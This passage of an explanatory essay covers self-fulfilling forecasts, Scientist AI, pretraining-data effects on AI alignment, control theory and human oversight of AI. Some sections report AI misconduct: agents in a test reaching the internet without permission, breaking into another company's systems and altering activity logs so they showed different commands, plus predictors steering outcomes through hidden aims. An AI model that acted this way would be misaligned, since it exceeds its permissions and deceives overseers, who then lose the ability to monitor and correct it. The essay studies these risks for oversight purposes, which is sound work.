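R is the largest share of untrained predictors with about the same training error that would be dangerous. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because training never rewards those errors for the harm they do.

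In Bengio and colleagues' example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm occurs only if it misses danger in 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single hidden cause, such as a mistaken idea of what distress looks like, could produce thousands of the errors together. Bengio and colleagues call the number illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the example gives little reason to think that R is small. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that R is small for any specific scenario, and that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Tests alone couldn't certify that R is small enough, though they could show that it is too large.

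Consequence-invariance also has limits as a safeguard. The formal version requires training to treat futures alike if the starting beliefs give no basis for distinguishing them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the limits with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the forecast chance whenever the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor that met the condition couldn't steer the number to 10, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. But it could keep the number near zero, because pulling it back equally hard from either side treats positive and negative numbers alike. Bengio and colleagues also say that the condition is hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour.

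They answer several more general objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A capable predictor will learn to influence the world to reduce its errors | Training gives it no reward for doing so |
| Training could still produce a hidden aim by chance | Acting on it would take coordinated errors, which are rare and which training penalises |
| The network may know things that its answers don't reveal | It has to give reasons in words that people can check, although this solves only part of the problem |
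| Systems that act will outcompete one that only predicts | The scaffold can search, use tools and take actions, under rules people can read |

The last reply places the risk in a part of the system that the theorem doesn't cover. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the predictor's answers. The paper also leaves open what happens when several such predictors interact.

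Customers could bring selection back even if every developer followed the plan. Suppose ten companies sold forecasts to central banks, and the banks renewed the contracts of the companies with the lowest errors. The companies that published 0.98 would tend to win, for the same reason as before. Rules in the scaffold against causing runs would prevent this, but a company could gain customers by dropping them.

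Even if the plan works completely, whoever writes the scaffold's rules will still have to choose between futures, a choice otherwise left to accident, training or hidden aims. For the bank this seems easy, since hardly anyone wants a run. But an election forecast can draw voters to the predicted winner, so there might be two correct forecasts, each leading to a different winner. Writing a rule to select the less harmful forecast would then mean deciding who should govern. Bengio and colleagues say that people must decide what counts as harm, and that a definition able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

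### Forecasts about AI as training data

Forecasts can also influence AI more slowly, through training data. People publish forecasts of how AI will behave, and developers train the next models on internet text that includes them. If many people predict that AI will be deceptive, a model might learn that AIs deceive people.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI has this kind of effect. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained one on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one set and well in the other.

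They then gave the models short scenarios, such as designing a successor, and asked them to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. About two-thirds of the questions involved situations like those in the invented documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
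| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is mixed. Training a model on them raised misaligned choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered and had no effect elsewhere. All four models then received the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Afterwards, the model trained on bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

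Good examples had a larger and more lasting effect. After the further training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training produced most of the benefit.

These results don't show that forecasts of dangerous AI make AI dangerous. The added documents included news reports, research papers and science fiction describing what AI systems did, and weren't strictly forecasts. The filter removed text about fictional villains as well as serious discussion, so the improvement from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to removing forecasts. The tests also measured which of two written options a model chose, and a model may act differently during a long task.

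Scientist AI's method of sorting text might weaken this loop, because a forecast that AI will deceive people would enter the data only as a claim someone had made. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Warnings about AI can also lead people to prevent what they describe, just as a collision alarm can prompt a driver to brake. Tice and colleagues' results give little reason to stop publishing such warnings, even if ordinary models train on them, because adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing the discussion of AI did.

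## What oversight requires of people who depend on a predictor

People who depend on a predictor still have to decide which outcomes they want and notice when it goes wrong, even if it has no aims of its own. These people are overseers, who are responsible for judging a system's behaviour and can change or stop it. A well-known theorem seems to show that nobody can control a system without a model of it. If that applied to overseers, relying on an opaque predictor would never be enough for oversight.

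### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described a basic limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose people draw between 1 and 12 whole units of water from the tank each hour. A controller sees how much they drew and can then add 4, 8 or 12 units. A good rule is to add 4 after a draw of 1 to 4, 8 after a draw of 5 to 8, and 12 after a draw of 9 to 12. The tank then ends the hour 0, 1, 2 or 3 units above its starting level.

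No rule can reduce these four results to three. With three settings for twelve draws, at least one setting has to serve four or more draws, and each of those draws leaves the tank at a different level. In general,

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". The controller would need twelve settings to hold the tank at one exact level.

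The law applies only where the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes. An overseer who can only let a complicated machine run or stop it can therefore still control it, if stopping it gives an acceptable outcome whatever the fault. For example, opening a large drain empties the tank whatever is wrong with it, which deals with every fault if an empty tank is acceptable. It wouldn't be acceptable if the tank cooled a furnace. Similarly, a pilot can't deal with every fault in an autopilot by switching it off, because someone still has to fly the aircraft.

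### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made a stronger claim. In their setup, the system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the two together produce an outcome. They count a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

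The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always giving the response whose outcome is more common overall, so the best regulators never mix responses that have different outcomes in the same state. They might still mix responses that have the same outcome, but this adds complexity for no benefit. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives exactly one response in each state, and Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule from states to responses a model of the system.

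The proof establishes much less than the title states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions criticism of the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

The tank shows how loose they are. If it has an overflow pipe at 100 and someone leaves the tap open, the level stays at 100 as long as the tap adds water at least as fast as people draw it. The regulator does the same thing in every state, so its "model" contains no information about the tank. A regulator that always emptied the tank would also be perfect by this measure, because low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable, even if nobody wants it.

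*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the theorem also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. The tank's controller lacks this because its gauge is slow. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers such premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that allows for partial information. They show that an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as well as on the regulator.

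The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a more demanding result from control engineering. Roughly, a controller can fully cancel a lasting disturbance only if it contains something that reproduces the disturbance. Suppose people draw 5 units from the tank at every step while the controller corrects 30% of the shortfall. The level settles at about 83 instead of 100, because the controller adds 5 units only when the shortfall is about 17. To reach 100, the controller could keep a running total of past shortfalls, which would come to represent the steady draw.

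None of these results requires a person to hold the model. If someone chooses the target and a machine does everything else, the person and the machine together are the regulator, and the whole model can be in the machine. The person still has a separate control task: keeping the machine's behaviour acceptable. But a rule such as "switch it off if the level passes 230" could count as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Whether an overseer needs to understand more than such a rule depends on what can go wrong.

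### Whether forecasts and a stop button are enough

Suppose a learned predictor also sets the tank's inflow. A person can ask it to forecast the level under different ways of controlling the inflow, and can switch it off.

One view is that an overseer needs only reliable conditional forecasts and the power to stop. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar division of labour, in which a predictor estimates the consequences of actions while people set the risk thresholds and decide what needs their approval. Lu and Bengio also want independent checks. The opposing view is that someone who can't explain a system can't judge which questions to ask, notice a change of regime or contest a forecast.

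Good forecasts can let people control a system they understand poorly. Suppose someone who wants to keep a tank's water level steady asks a predictor about several rules a machine could use to correct a shortfall. The predictor forecasts that the level will settle without overshooting if the machine allows for the water it has already added. The person chooses that rule and keeps the level steady without knowing why the rule works.

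Forecasts also make the stop button more useful. Suppose the tank's rim is at 200 and the machine corrects 70% of the shortfall without allowing for the gauge's delay. Someone who waits for the gauge to pass 120 will press the button at step 4, but the tank overflows at step 3. A forecast at the start would let them stop the machine in time, even if they didn't know the gauge was slow.

The opposing view is stronger if the gauge sticks at 100. People keep drawing 5 units each step, but the machine detects no shortfall and adds nothing. It forecasts a reading of 100 each time, and the gauge reads 100. After 12 steps the tank holds only 40 units, yet the machine's forecasts have all matched the gauge. If the person asks what adding 10 units would do, it predicts 110. Nothing in the forecasts gives the person a reason to press the button.

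Someone who knows that water is leaving and sees that none is coming in can tell that the reading is false without knowing why the tank swings. Popowski and colleagues point out that people can use a refrigerator's controls without knowing its thermodynamic cycle, as long as they can work out how it would respond to what they do. Many MIT students couldn't tell when a department store was fullest, so even a model this simple takes practice.

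A dipstick would reveal the fault even to someone who understood nothing about it, so a defender of forecasts and a stop button could reply that the person needs only a dipstick. But someone has to suspect that a gauge could stick before providing a dipstick, and how often to use it depends on how fast the tank can drain. If it drains 5 units a step, a person who wants to catch the fault before losing more than 30 units has to dip at least every six steps. Someone also has to decide how to refill the tank while the machine can't be trusted.

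The person on duty therefore doesn't need an explanation of the tank if people who have one chose the checks and someone who has one can take over before a failure does serious harm. In some jobs there isn't time for anyone else to take over. Wood regards military uses of AI as the most difficult cases because soldiers often have to decide quickly and may have no way to get outside advice.

A recent incident shows that people can have evidence of a risk and the power to stop, yet use neither well. Lu and Bengio recount that in late May 2026 an OpenAI team saw AI agents in a cybersecurity test communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The team didn't recognise the wider risk, and the tests continued. Security monitoring prompted a broader investigation on 19 July, after the agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. More forecasts might have helped,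 but the team first had to recognise that its own observations were a reason to ask for them.

### What the law asks and what people can do

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. As appropriate to the case, overseers must be able to

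- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article requires people to understand the AI system, but contains little about understanding what it predicts. An overseer who knew that the tank's predictor relied on one gauge would meet that requirement fairly well, but would also need to know something about the water to notice that the gauge had stuck.

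Companies don't yet have to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026).

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. With the stuck gauge, the person on duty has a working stop button and intends to use it properly, but doesn't know that they should press it. A tired overseer with a dipstick might know this and still fail to act.

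In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human overseer appears to provide protection and can take the blame. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

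Experiments on automation bias give him considerable support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Knowing more about mammograms seems to have given the radiologists only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

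Explanations don't reliably protect people from a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9 points lower than without the model.

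Training people to use AI may not stop them from following its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice scored about 85% on average, and those who received advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. Every doctor had taken the course, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

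People in these studies were free to ignore the machine, but many followed it when it was wrong. The researchers planted errors far more often than a good predictor would make them, so the results don't show how often people would fail in ordinary work. They could fail less often there because the advice is usually right, but they may also stop looking for errors if they almost never see one.

### Six requirements when the predictor is in the loop

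People can't count on overseers to stay vigilant, so they need arrangements that require little vigilance. Each of these requirements prevents a failure that can occur when forecasts affect the system.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Know who acts on the forecast | Mistaking an outcome that the forecast produced for evidence of accuracy |
| Ask for conditional forecasts | Asking for a single number when none is correct, or when the number hides a choice |
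| Measure outcomes by a route the predictor doesn't control | Scoring a predictor on readings that it has altered or that share its faults |
| Withhold forecasts in some randomly chosen cases | Being unable to tell whether the forecasts help or harm |
| Keep simple models that people can reason with | Having nobody who can notice an impossible forecast or take over |
| Decide openly among self-fulfilling forecasts | Letting accident, training or a hidden aim select the future |

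Finding out who acts on a forecast mostly requires keeping records. For the tank, a log of the inflow shows what the machine did after each forecast. A hospital could record whether a doctor saw the model's prediction before choosing a treatment, though this would take some of the doctor's time. A central bank can't keep such a record for a public forecast, because it can't list the depositors who read it. It could survey a sample of depositors, but the survey might make them nervous.

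A conditional forecast covers one plan at a time. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible plans, and twenty make more than a million, so overseers have to choose which plans to ask about. When the predictor also controls the system, the question "what if you add 70 units now?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what the machine will do at the next step. Overseers therefore have to ask about whole rules for acting, such as always correcting 30% of the shortfall. They can't fully remove the forecast's influence when people react to the forecast itself, as in the bank run.

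An independent measurement can't rely on the predictor's instruments or be affected by its actions. The dipstick meets this condition because the machine doesn't read it and can't alter it. Lu and Bengio propose something similar for AI agents, a monitor that receives copies of everything an agent does through a one-way channel and reports to people by a separate path. Lu and Bengio also report that the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale.

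Overseers also need to check whether outcomes match what people wanted, because a predictor that influences outcomes can make its own forecasts come true. A predictor that controls the flow of water into a tank could forecast that the tank will be empty, then cut off the inflow and let it drain. Dipstick readings would confirm the forecast even if people wanted the tank full. Independent measurement requires staff and equipment, and it comes too late when outcomes take decades to appear.

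Random withholding, which van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospitals, can require many cases. If forecasts would reduce some harm from 30% of cases to 15%, researchers would need about 120 cases with forecasts and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. For a reduction from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 of each. The method also leaves some people without a forecast that might have protected them, so it suits new predictors of uncertain value better than proven flood warnings. If everyone reads the same forecast, the forecaster can use the method only by withholding it from everyone at random times.

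Simple models need little computing power, but keeping them in people's heads takes a lot of effort. Popowski and colleagues note that linear models can be harder to grasp than deep networks if their inputs are convoluted, and that the effort involved affects whether people check an AI system's errors at all. An organisation therefore has to choose models its staff can use, and give the staff practice without the predictor. Held's hierarchy of models offers a way to find good simple models, though for some systems nobody may find one that is even roughly right.

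People who have a simple model may also be tempted to override a better one. Someone who thinks the tank needs more water because the gauge is low may be ignoring water already on its way, just as players of the beer game ignored orders they had already placed. It is safer to investigate when the simple model's output differs sharply from the predictor's, and to switch to the simple model only if the predictor turns out to be faulty.

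Choosing openly between self-fulfilling forecasts takes time and invites political argument, which may be appropriate when the forecasts lead to different winners of an election. But if officials debated in public whether to forecast a 5% or a 98% chance of a bank run, the debate might start one. A legislature could agree on a general rule beforehand, such as always choosing, among the forecasts that would prove accurate, the one with the least expected loss to depositors. Auditors could check afterwards that officials had followed it. This is less open than debating each forecast, but accountable people would still make the choice.

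### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. No area of the work had reached AL5.

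Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The index describes the present, but people can use it to forecast when AI might develop its own successors. Claude would then help determine both how fast that development happens and the measurements used to forecast it.

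Small rating errors could distort the measured share of work that Claude leads. Suppose Claude leads or collaborates on 90% of the work, and the rating model mistakes one in ten collaborations for work that Claude led. A true share of about 19% would then appear as 26%. If Anthropic had changed the rating model between February and August, part of the rise could come from that change. Outsiders could check the share to within about four percentage points by rating 400 randomly chosen tasks themselves, but they would need access to confidential records and enough knowledge of AI research to tell leading from collaborating.

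Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. For now, evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already measured Anthropic's progress in a different way. It worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and relied largely on benchmark scores rather than ratings of work records. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate can't confirm the 26%,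 which measures something else. But METR also checked another of the company's accounts, its public risk report in August, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its finding that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is harder to establish. METR put it at about 80%, with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and its use of questions that people find hard to answer in a calibrated way.

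Randomly withholding AI tools would give better evidence than polls. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, randomly choosing which of their real tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic today, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to repeat the experiment there. Anthropic would have to let some work go more slowly, and the result would apply to individual tasks rather than to the whole company.

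A simple model helps to make sense of the figures in the meantime. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/12)

This reaches 2 when *f* is about 0.55, so staff could be right about the work they had in mind even if the company as a whole only doubled its pace. The 26% can't explain a doubling by itself. Even if Claude did that share instantly, the company's work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, and the rest of the speed-up would have to come from work in which AI assists people. Staff told METR that such assistance was the main source. The model treats shares of work as shares of time and leaves out the time experiments wait for computers, so it can be used to check whether the figures are compatible but not to replace them.

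The index does little to help people choose between actions, because it doesn't forecast what each one would lead to. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. A government deciding what to require of the company would want to know how fast its models would improve, and how safe they would be, if that share were 20% or if people had to approve more of Claude's work. METR reported no evidence of major obstacles to progress in the next 12 months, but that is a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes, and METR had little confidence in it.

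People at Anthropic also see very little of what the company's agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see no more than about one in a million through this route.

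Ashby's law implies that this arrangement can work only if the automated monitors supply most of the variety in the response. People can't learn what the monitors miss from the 50 cases, because the monitors selected them. People could also read transcripts chosen at random, which would reveal a common failure but almost certainly miss a rare one. As with the flood predictor's 300 storms, finding nothing wrong in 300 transcripts would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, but 1% of 50 million is 500,000 a week.

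It is hard to know who acts on the index. Anthropic intends it for the public, governments and outside researchers, but rival companies read it too. Suppose each company speeds up or slows down when it expects the others to. Then a forecast of either a race or a slowdown could prove correct if the companies believed it. Nobody has shown that AI companies respond this way, but Anthropic already considers how others might use what it reveals. It removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster.
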